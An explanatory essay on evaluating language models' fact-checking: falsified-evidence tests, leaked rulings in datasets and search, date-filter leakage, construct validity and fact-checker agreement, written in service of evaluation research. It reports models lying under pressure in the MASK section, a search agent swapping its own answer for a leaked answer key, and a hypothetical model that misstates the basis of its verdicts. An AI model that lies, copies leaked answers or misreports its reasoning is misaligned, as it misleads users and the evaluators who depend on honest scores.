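Removing evidence shows whether a model can judge a claim without it. Falsifying the evidence goes further by making the documents support a different verdict. Researchers use the term "context-memory conflict" for a disagreement between a document and a model's stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflicts between documents and from contradictions within the stored knowledge.

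How a tester falsifies a document greatly affects whether a model accepts it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first swapped a single name, as earlier researchers had done. One altered text in effect described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered that the capital was Washington, and other models also tended to keep their remembered answers. The researchers then had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer, without such obvious clues, and the models mostly accepted them.

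Their models accepted contradicting evidence less often when the documents disagreed. When GPT-4 was given one passage that agreed with its remembered answer and two that contradicted it, it still gave the remembered answer in about half of the cases in which it chose one of the two answers. With two contradicting passages and none in agreement, it did so in 9%. Search engines often return pages that disagree, so a model that accepts a single false document may still give its remembered answer in ordinary use.

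Sun and colleagues applied this kind of test, which they called PAVE, to fact-checked claims, including numerical ones from QuanTemp. They used GPT-4o to falsify the evidence, either by swapping key names or by rewriting the text to change its meaning. As in the older experiments, the rewritten text misled most models more often than the swapped names did.

PAVE sorts the claims into four groups, by whether the model's answer without evidence is stable and whether it is correct. Correct answers then face false evidence and wrong ones true evidence, which gives two rates:

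- **Persistence rate**: the share of correct verdicts that the model keeps despite false evidence.
- **Correction rate**: the share of wrong verdicts that the model puts right after reading true evidence.

The margin combines them:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1.

The margin is the rate at which true evidence corrects the model minus the rate at which false evidence misleads it. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 0.4075 + 0.7170 − 1 = 0.1245 for stable answers and 0.6699 + 0.4405 − 1 = 0.1104 for unstable ones. Sun and colleagues add the two margins and report +0.235.

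| Model | Stable answers: persistence | Stable answers: correction | Unstable answers: persistence | Unstable answers: correction | Margin, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | 44.1% | 67.0% | +0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 48.5% | 60.0% | +0.085 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | 25.3% | 57.6% | −0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | 33.0% | 40.2% | −0.661 |

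Adding the two margins gives unstable answers as much weight as stable ones, although DeepSeek-V3's answers were unstable on only about 7% of the claims. The sum can also range from −2 to +2 rather than −1 to +1, so the totals look more extreme than they are.

### What a negative margin means

A model that always follows the documents corrects every error but also replaces every correct answer with a wrong one, so its margin is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A model that never changes its verdict also has a margin of 0. Llama 3 8B did worse than both. On its stable answers, false evidence changed 70% of the correct verdicts, while true evidence changed only 31% of the wrong ones.

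A difference in clarity between the two kinds of evidence is a more likely explanation than a bias toward falsehoods. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the original, while the true evidence came from real fact-checks and may often have been indirect or incomplete. The claims also differ, since those that a model gets wrong without evidence are probably harder for it even with evidence.

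Two further results from Sun and colleagues support this. They tested the models on true claims about events of 2024 and 2025, with the news reports as evidence. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of these claims after reading the report, even when it had consistently rejected them before. On a set of 3,000 health claims, the same model corrected 74% of its stable errors, which brought its total margin to −0.007. Its margin was −0.661 on a different dataset, so the score depends a good deal on which dataset is used.

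The comparison between models is safer, since they were all given the same kinds of evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B was right on 88% of the claims and DeepSeek-V3 on 64%. When given false evidence, both were right on about 45%. Qwen3-32B's lead disappeared, although its results varied a lot from run to run. Size also seems to help, as Llama 3 70B reached a margin of 0.50.

### Opposite rewards for the same belief

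Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, and it did poorly for opposite reasons. Deng and colleagues found that it kept too many verdicts after its evidence was removed, while Sun and colleagues found that it abandoned too many when the evidence was false. In both cases the model may start with a true belief that it could defend from memory, which Deng and colleagues want it to set aside and Sun and colleagues want it to keep.

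The two demands are compatible in principle, because missing evidence differs from false evidence. A person might decline to vouch for a claim that has no source and still reject a source that is plainly wrong. But a model can also meet both demands without checking anything. The table shows three hypothetical models judging the Facebook post about the fries.

| What the model relies on | Real supplier pages | No supplier pages | Pages that name only Gates's farms |
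|---|---|---|---|
| The pages alone | False | Not enough information | True |
| Memory alone | False | False | False |
| Memory, but it answers only if it sees pages about suppliers | False | Not enough information | False |

The model that relies only on the pages passes the deletion test and fails the persistence test, and the model that relies only on memory does the reverse. The only model that passes both gives a verdict only when it has pages, but takes that verdict from memory regardless of their contents. The correction rate would reveal this, but only on claims where the model's memory is wrong.

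A newsroom has good reason to prefer a model that changes its verdict when the evidence changes, since its editors need a source they can open. The facts a model has memorized can also be out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least effective at changing models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. A model most needs to rely on a recent document instead of its memory for these facts.

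Persistence makes more sense for a chatbot that searches the open web, where anyone can publish a convincing false page. If the chatbot has correctly rejected a vaccine rumour, its users are better off if one bad search result doesn't change its answer. But persistence is only desirable in a model that also accepts corrections, so a developer should look at the two rates separately and not just at the margin.

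To estimate how well a model would check claims about events after its training data ended, a tester can tell it to treat the documents as genuine. A verdict then counts as correct if it follows the documents, even if they are false. A high persistence rate in this test suggests that the model would check such claims poorly.

PAVE's models had to choose between "support" and "refute". A more useful answer to a false document would often be that the document contradicts what the model has learned and needs checking. Disclosing this conflict would protect the chatbot's users and alert the newsroom's editors.

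### Newer models and the wording of the instruction

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from a study that used questions instead of claims. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, many about who directed or wrote something, and put a sentence with a false answer before each question. The table shows how often three of the models gave the false answer. The last two rows come from a smaller test with 100 of the questions.

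| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then the question | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| The model answers first, then sees the false sentence | 84% | 85% | 53% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge, not the document | 6% | 8% | 71% |

So changing the instruction can almost reverse the result. This probably explains some of the difference between the two fact-checking studies. In their prompts, Sun and colleagues invite the model to use its internal knowledge as well as the evidence, while Deng and colleagues forbid it from using that knowledge. A model that keeps its verdict therefore breaks its instructions in the deletion test but not in PAVE. Scores from the two tests would be easier to compare if testers ran each with both instructions.

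Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52%, so the high rates in the first row include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. But even on the one-third of questions about the most popular subjects, both models gave the false answer 99% of the time when the false sentence was included.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can evidently follow a document when told to. But each document in this experiment contained an answer, so the results don't show what the same models would do with a document that leaves the question open. Deng and colleagues' models fell back on their old verdicts in that situation.

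In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia texts with invented ones and adjusted the questions to match, so the reasoning stayed the same but a remembered answer would be wrong. All nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. The largest fall on one type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo 3 model.

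However, when the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar names seem to help a model reason about a text even when it isn't recalling the answer. A fact-checking model may likewise lose accuracy when a tester puts invented names in its evidence. The tester should therefore count how many of the new errors repeat the original verdict before attributing the drop to memory.

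## Search results that contain the ruling or later knowledge

A model that has never seen PolitiFact's ruling on the french fries can find it with a single search. Live search therefore replaces the shortcut of remembering a ruling with the shortcut of looking it up, which also works for claims made after the model's knowledge cutoff.

A search on the Facebook post might return a fact-checker's ruling, such as PolitiFact's article or Full Fact's earlier one, a news story that repeats the ruling, or evidence that did not exist when someone made the claim. Suppose McDonald's had published a complete list of its potato growers in the autumn of 2024. A model that read the list and rejected the post would have checked the claim against evidence, but PolitiFact's reporter could not have had that evidence in July. The model's score would therefore be a poor measure of how well it checks new claims.

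### Datasets that included the answer

Researchers ran into this problem before chatbots could search. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examined datasets that pair claims with evidence. It required the evidence to be sufficient for the verdict and "unleaked", meaning that all of it existed before fact-checkers had verified the claim. None of the ten datasets with real misinformation met both conditions. Liar-Plus, for example, takes its evidence from the fact-checking article itself.

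They looked most closely at MultiFC, a dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with snippets from a Google search for each claim. They used software to search the snippets for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale phrases, and found leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims. When they checked samples by hand, 97 of 100 flagged claims had leaked evidence, as did 32 of 100 unflagged claims, which puts the true share at about 77%. Some leaks came from unlikely places, such as a Pinterest snippet that said it was fake news that the singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group.

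To see whether a system would exploit the leaks, the researchers trained BERT to label PolitiFact claims using the claim and these snippets. It was right on 59.3% of the claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% of the others. With only the snippets, it scored 59.2% and 23.0%, so it can hardly have been checking the claims when it did see them.

Deleting the leaked snippets would have left the dataset with little useful evidence. Among the 68 claims in the second sample that had no leaks, only five had evidence against any part of them. One false claim held that COVID-19 vaccines could lead to the deaths of half a million sharks. Nobody had published an article saying that sharks were safe, so fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil from sharks. Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims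 and found only 20 cases where the evidence contradicted the claim without the fact-checkers having to know where the claim came from. The fact-check is often the first document that contradicts a rumour, which makes it hard to build a dataset that has good evidence but no leaks.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to exclude such pages from AVeriTeC. Their annotators could not cite the fact-checking article, and their search bar showed only pages that Google dated before the claim. Still, about 6% of the answers in one part of the dataset came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had ruled on the same claim earlier. A date limit does not remove earlier rulings, so it would also leave Full Fact's 2023 article in a search on the 2024 post. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call their guarantee that the evidence predates the claim "approximate", because Google only estimates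 when a page appeared.

AVeriTeC's evidence also reflects the ruling in a way that checking its dates would not reveal. The annotators read the fact-check first and then looked for evidence that followed its reasoning, preferably the documents it linked to. Someone who starts with only the claim has to find those documents among thousands of others without knowing that they matter.

### Looking up PolitiFact's label

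The study of 15 models by DeVerna and colleagues can be used to compare recalling a ruling with looking it up. Standard models without search mostly failed to reproduce PolitiFact's labels, although the rulings had been online for up to 17 years. GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.27, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35.

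With search, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini in 44%. Many of the other answers had no links. Among all answers with at least one link, about seven in ten linked to that article. When the researchers also supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the shares were 59% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-4o mini.

These percentages probably understate how often the models retrieved a ruling, because a model can retrieve a page without citing it, and both models also frequently cited Snopes and FactCheck.org. But a link does not prove that the model copied the label. Comparing accuracy on answers with and without the link would be a better test of copying, although claims whose fact-checks are easy to find may also be easier to judge.

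The summaries more clearly contained the answer, since they ended with PolitiFact's ruling. The right summary was among the three closest matches for 96% of the claims and among the six closest for 98%. With nine summaries, DeepSeek-V3 reached a macro-F1 of 0.89, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment supports the point about access much better than the point about reasoning, because a simple program that copied the label from the closest summary would presumably score well too. Removing the labels would have made the test harder, but perhaps not by much, since the researchers had asked for summaries that focused on each article's main conclusion.

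Looking up rulings is still useful, and Glockner and colleagues want automatic systems to do it, even though they criticize leaked evidence. For example, a tool that matched the 2024 post about the fries to Full Fact's earlier article could have answered readers at once. A good model for such a tool finds the ruling and repeats it accurately.

But the test was too easy for that purpose, because the researchers' database contained the right article for every claim they tested. People also ask about claims that nobody has checked and about variants of checked claims, such as the milder meme about Gates's potatoes that Snopes called factual. If the database held only the ruling on the Facebook post, a model that copied the closest match would wrongly label the milder meme false. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news, where performance may be worse.

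### The same claims with and without a date limit

Lu and Setiawan, who masked names to test for memory, also tried to measure how much evidence from after the claim helps. They first removed evidence from fact-checking sites so that the model could not read a ruling there. They then prepared two sets of evidence for each of 2,513 AVeriTeC claims. The point-in-time set contained only pages they could show had existed by the claim's date, and the other set had no date limit. Qwen3-14B read up to five pieces of evidence from one set or the other and judged whether the claim was supported or refuted.

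| Claims | Number | Accuracy, point-in-time | Accuracy, no date limit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some early evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| No early evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

The model scored 75.3% when it was given no evidence for any claim. Telling it to rely only on the evidence increased the gap in macro-F1 from 7.9 to 9.0 points, as we would expect if the extra evidence caused the gap. (The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.)

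It is less clear what the extra evidence consists of, because many web pages have no reliable date. Lu and Setiawan looked for one in each page's address and then in its code, and found a date they trusted for about 40% of 5,565 pieces of evidence. Of these, 19% were later than the claim, despite AVeriTeC's date-limited search bar. For another 40%, the only date was when the Internet Archive saved a copy. A copy saved before the claim proves that the page already existed, but a later copy doesn't establish when the page first appeared. The page may have been years old by then, and AVeriTeC's annotators archived their evidence themselves while building the dataset. The researchers excluded pages with only a late copy from the point-in-time set, along with the 19% of all the evidence for which they found no date.

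The date limit therefore removed a lot of evidence that may have been available in time. Without the limit, only 7.7% of the evidence the model read definitely postdated the claim, while about 60% could have been from before or after it. The comparison is thus partly another deletion test, and some of the gap may come from having more evidence rather than later evidence. For this reason, Lu and Setiawan call the 3.1 points an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The 9.0 points are even harder to interpret, because the group with no early evidence must include claims whose early evidence had no usable date.

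The effect of hindsight could also be larger than 3.1 points. When a page had several equally reliable dates, the researchers used the earliest, so a page that was published before the claim and updated afterwards could pass the filter with its newer content. Such pages would raise the point-in-time score and make the effect of hindsight look smaller. The researchers did not check a sample of their dates by hand, so it is not known how common these pages are.

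When the experiment was repeated on 5,537 claims from QuanTemp++, an extension of QuanTemp, accuracy with and without the date limit differed by only 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. But 91% of the evidence already met the date limit, and 70% of the claims had identical evidence in both conditions. The model had little later evidence to use, so the result does not show that it would ignore such evidence.

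### Blocking the pages that give the answer

A tester who allows live search can block fact-checking sites, as Quelle and Bovet did with PolitiFact, or limit results by date. The table shows how each method would treat four pages about the fries, assuming the list of blocked sites is complete and every date is correct. Two of the pages are invented.

| Page | Block fact-checking sites | Allow only pages from before 8 July 2024 |
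|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's ruling, July 2024 | Gone | Gone |
| Full Fact's ruling, September 2023 | Gone | Still there |
| A news story that repeats PolitiFact's ruling | Still there | Gone |
| A supplier list from autumn 2024 | Still there | Gone |

Whether to remove Full Fact's article from the search results depends on the purpose of the test. PolitiFact's reporter could have read the article in July 2024, so it counts as evidence available at the time, but a model that copies its conclusion has not checked the claim.

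Lists of blocked sites are incomplete in practice. In MultiFC, blocking recognised fact-checking addresses would not have removed the leaks found for 2,268 claims, because none of the snippets for those claims came from such an address. These leaks were detectable only from the snippets' wording.

Tests with exam questions have the same weakness. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out a different answer but replaced it with the published one. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15% on the affected questions and by much less on the whole test,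 partly because so few questions were affected. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

Finding the answer does not always raise the score. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam. It got 99% right with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added very little. On a harder set, Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, had the right answer in 19% of cases just before it found such a page and in 79% just after. This gap somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer.

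Wang and colleagues estimate that overall scores are inflated by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from comparing Tongyi's accuracy on a set of 149 questions (24.8%) with its accuracy on the questions for which its searches returned no suspicious site (20.8%). The agent found a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can account for at most two points of the four-point gap. The rest of the gap may exist because the 149 questions were easier.

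An agent limited to trusted sources can still find leaked answers if the test was built from those sources. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions. But it found them for 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles.

Fact-checkers publish their rulings so that people will find them, and many add ClaimReview tags to help with this, whereas exam answers mostly reach the web by accident. Search results should therefore leak the answers much more often in tests of fact-checking than in tests built from exam questions. The links to PolitiFact in nearly half of GPT-4o's answers suggest that they do.

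### Date filters that let later pages through

Researchers who test forecasting also need to keep later knowledge out of search results, because they often use questions whose outcomes are already known. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well search engines' date filters do this. For 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they searched for pages from before each question opened. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome.

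| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model's ratings exactly matched human annotators' ratings for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, so the percentages are approximate. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

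Some pages had changed since they were first published. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Google also returned a 2016 article with nothing new in its main text but a link at the side to news of a launch in December 2023. Similarly, an old article about Bill Gates's farmland could have a link beside it to PolitiFact's ruling on the fries.

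Checking the date on a page doesn't always show whether it contains later knowledge. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by leaving something out. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so it was easy to infer that none had broken out by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on scores by having a model forecast the outcomes of 93 yes-or-no questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without search, 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, and 0.108 with the pages that revealed the most. Almost all of the improvement on these questions came from the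 leaks. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer.

Leaks were more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change. This is a problem for date-limited searches on AVeriTeC today, since more than three quarters of its claims date from before November 2020.

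The order of search results could reveal later knowledge even if every page were unchanged and correctly dated. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "October 7" with a date limit of 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East ranked near the top, although the date only became associated with the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit did not favor such articles. Similarly, when a model searches for an old claim, the search engine may rank documents higher because they later proved decisive.

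### Frozen collections

El Lahib and colleagues recommend, but did not try, testing models on frozen copies of web pages with known dates. These pages can't change, and every model gets the same ones. The tester also needs a search tool that works only from this collection, so that pages aren't ranked by what became relevant later. El Lahib and colleagues describe one forecasting benchmark that returns only stored pages but still relies on a live Google search to rank them.

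Errors in building a frozen collection can also let in later pages. The organisers of the 2024 competition on AVeriTeC supplied a collection of pages for each claim, and 13 of the 16 teams that described their systems used it. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* reports that an error with date formats had let in pages published after some of the claims, including fact-checking articles. At least one team noticed the error. The organisers later released a corrected version, but some of the competition's scores may partly reflect rulings that systems had looked up.

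A model can still use its memory when the evidence collection contains no rulings or later knowledge. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition to verify claims with images, where evidence was limited to pages from before each claim. Only 22 of the test claims were newer than January 2025, the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model could have learned the rulings on nearly all the others in training.

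Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't reliably work. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 and mentions Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company. Models leaked less later information when the instruction explicitly ruled it out than when the instruction asked them to imagine an earlier date. They also leaked less when the instruction came before the question than when it came after. Training two small Qwen models to spot such leaks in candidate answers lowered their average leakage by 42 and 38 percentage points.

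## What a valid measurement of fact-checking ability requires

A developer who reports 80% accuracy on old PolitiFact claims may not have measured the model's ability to check facts. The score may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality the tester says it measures. Psychologists developed this concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A tester can't observe verification directly either, because the tester sees only the model's verdict.

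For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they measured, but only 53% included evidence that they measured it, and 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The paper recommends specifying what does not count as the ability being tested (for instance, repeating memorised answers does not count as reasoning) and measuring the ability's parts separately.

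"Fact-checking ability" can mean knowing facts, agreeing with professional fact-checkers, verifying new claims, or honestly saying what one believes. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so testing each one supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Old claims, closed-book | The model often agrees with fact-checkers | Whether it recalls rulings, recalls facts or guesses |
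| Claims about events after the cutoff, closed-book | The model guesses well from wording and background knowledge | Whether it can use evidence |
| Such claims with point-in-time evidence | The model can judge evidence that someone else has found | Whether it could find that evidence |
| Any claims, unrestricted search | Users of the product get the published answer | How it does before anyone has published one |
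| Questions about invented documents | The model reads documents accurately | How it handles real evidence |
| Questions with a reason to lie | The model says what it believes | Whether its beliefs are true |

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* uses the invented-document approach. Its software generates leases and other business documents from a database of made-up facts, so a model cannot answer from memory. The paper calls success on this test necessary but not sufficient for real-world performance. A model that misreads an invented lease will probably misread a supplier list too. Even a model that reads every lease correctly may still trust a hoax site.

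### Honesty and accuracy

A model that says all McDonald's fries come from Bill Gates's land is inaccurate but honest if it believes the claim. It is lying if it knows about the other growers and still presents the Facebook post as fact because a user wants it to.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a statement known to be true or false. The researchers ask the model about the statement neutrally three times and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then give the model a reason to lie, for example by asking it for a press statement. The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if what it says under this pressure contradicts its belief. The researchers count evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief separately.

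Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that a test of accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that always evades gets a perfect score. Ren and colleagues therefore also report how often each model was openly honest, which was at most 46% of the time for the models they show.

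An ordinary fact-checking test can't measure honesty because it gives the model no particular reason to say anything except what it believes. MASK wouldn't detect the problem either if a model remembered the ruling on the fries but wrote that it based its verdict on the supplier pages. The model's statement about the fries would match its belief, and only its account of how it reached the verdict would be wrong.

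### How far fact-checkers agree

If a score measures agreement with fact-checkers, its meaning depends on how reliable their rulings are. Researchers can rarely test this by comparing two rulings on the same claim. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 fact-checks from 39 organisations, and its software found that more than one organisation had checked only 2,977 claims, fewer than 3%. *Lost in translation* (2023) reports a higher share of repeated fact-checks in a multilingual collection, about 12%, though the share ranges from 7% to 32% depending on how similar two claims must be to count as the same.

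Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found 749 Snopes claims that matched one at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave 521 of them the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

- 98 came from Snopes's finer set of labels, which includes "Miscaptioned" and "Scam".
- 59 came from a difference in focus. Both organisations found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay raise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up.
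- 57 were not really the same claim.
- 13 came from timing, with Snopes answering "Unproven" and PolitiFact "False".
- One was a real contradiction, over what Ben Carson had meant by "anyone" in a remark about voter fraud.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high, which is fair if the question is whether fact-checkers contradict each other. Tests that use exact labels need more caution. Excluding the 98 claims affected by Snopes's extra labels and the 57 mismatched ones, Snopes and PolitiFact chose the same label for 521 of 594 claims, or 88%. If a model matches PolitiFact's exact labels much more often than that, it has most likely learned or looked up PolitiFact's rulings rather than judged the evidence better than Snopes did.

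Even 88% may overstate how often two independent checkers would agree. When PolitiFact ruled on a rumour about the rapper DMX, its article cited the check Snopes published three days earlier.

Degrees of falsehood are especially uncertain. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the Washington Post's and PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump's statements and found a correlation of only 0.45 between their scales. It also reports almost complete agreement on whether a statement was false at all. But the Post's database contains only statements the newspaper considered false or misleading, which left little room for disagreement about statements that both had listed. A better test is the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one of which appeared in the Post's database.

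Testers can measure this uncertainty by having several people rate the same items. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared three professional fact-checkers, who each researched the same 207 news articles, with small, politically balanced groups of laypeople, who read only the headline and opening. The groups' average ratings correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with one another. Such groups could give testers a cheap second opinion, but a correlation across many articles doesn't mean that a group can settle a claim that takes research.

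### Which claims get checked

Fact-checkers are selective about which claims they check. PolitiFact asks, among other things, whether a statement sounds wrong and whether people are likely to repeat it, and FactCheck.org usually stops work once a claim appears to be true, according to Markowitz and colleagues. Organisations also differ in which claims they choose. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) cites a comparison in which nine sources marked the sentences worth checking, and all nine picked the same sentence in only one of 880 cases.

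The way fact-checkers select claims affects what a model's score on those claims can predict. About 11% of PolitiFact's articles in the study by Lee and colleagues confirmed a claim as true or mostly true, compared with 29% at Snopes. If a model correctly labeled 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, it would call 812 claims false in a set of 1,000 with PolitiFact's proportions, and 801 of those labels would be correct. If a social network then ran the model on 1,000 ordinary posts, of which 50 were false, it would flag 45 of the false posts and 95 true ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. The model would be as accurate on true and false claims as before, but its test result would not have predicted this share of wrong flags.

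### Answers that go out of date

An answer key can also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used sets of factual questions. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change, and software searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. One test set still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered "India" was marked wrong.

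The last column of this table multiplies the other two to give the outdated share of the whole set.

| Question set | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated share of these | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

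The percentages are rough. Human reviewers judged only about 90% of a sample of the retrieved answers to be accurate. It would be surprising if the answers to nearly two thirds of BoolQ's changeable yes-or-no questions had flipped in six years. The results for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions are also odd, because they imply that it gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed but to only about one in six of the others. The software may have treated different wordings of the same answer as different facts.

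This problem is worse for fact-checked claims, because a claim can change status within days. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives the example of a claim about infection rates that may be wrong today but correct next week. A test set therefore needs separate labels for what the evidence supported when someone made the claim, whether the claim was true at that time, and whether the same words would be true now.

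| Claim | What the evidence then supported | True when made? | True today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China is the world's most populous country", 2018 | The claim | Yes | No |
| DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, 9 April 2021 | Neither side (Snopes: "Unproven") | No, by PolitiFact's later ruling | No |

A model given only the evidence available on 9 April should answer "not enough information" about DMX, but a test that scores answers only against PolitiFact's label will count this as an error. VERITAS, the benchmark that adds new claims every quarter, can have the same problem. Rothermel and colleagues tell testers to exclude evidence published after the claim, but they take the labels from later fact-checks, which may rest on newer evidence.

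### Confidence, abstention and sample size

Accuracy counts a confident error the same as a hesitant one, so it can rank models differently from squared error, which penalizes confident errors more. On the VERITAS claims from early 2026, without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right one of three labels 81% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude had the better squared error, 0.45 to Gemini's 0.64 (lower is better).

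Squared error rewards calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the claims on which it is 80% sure. Suppose every claim scores +1 (true) or −1 (false), and the model thinks a claim is true with probability p. Its expected error for an answer a is

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)(1 + a)²,

which is lowest at a = 2p − 1. A model that is 80% sure should answer 0.6, for an expected error of 0.64. If it answers +1 instead, its accuracy stays the same but its expected error rises to 0.80.

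If the model may abstain, the tester has to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong verdict. A newsroom might give one point for a correct verdict, none for an abstention and minus three for an error. If the model has probability p of being correct, answering has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which beats abstaining only when p is above 75%. The tester should tell the model about the penalty, since otherwise the score partly measures whether it guessed the rules. The tester should also count "not enough information" verdicts separately for claims with sufficient evidence and claims without it.

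Small test sets add another uncertainty. If a model gets a share p of n claims right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

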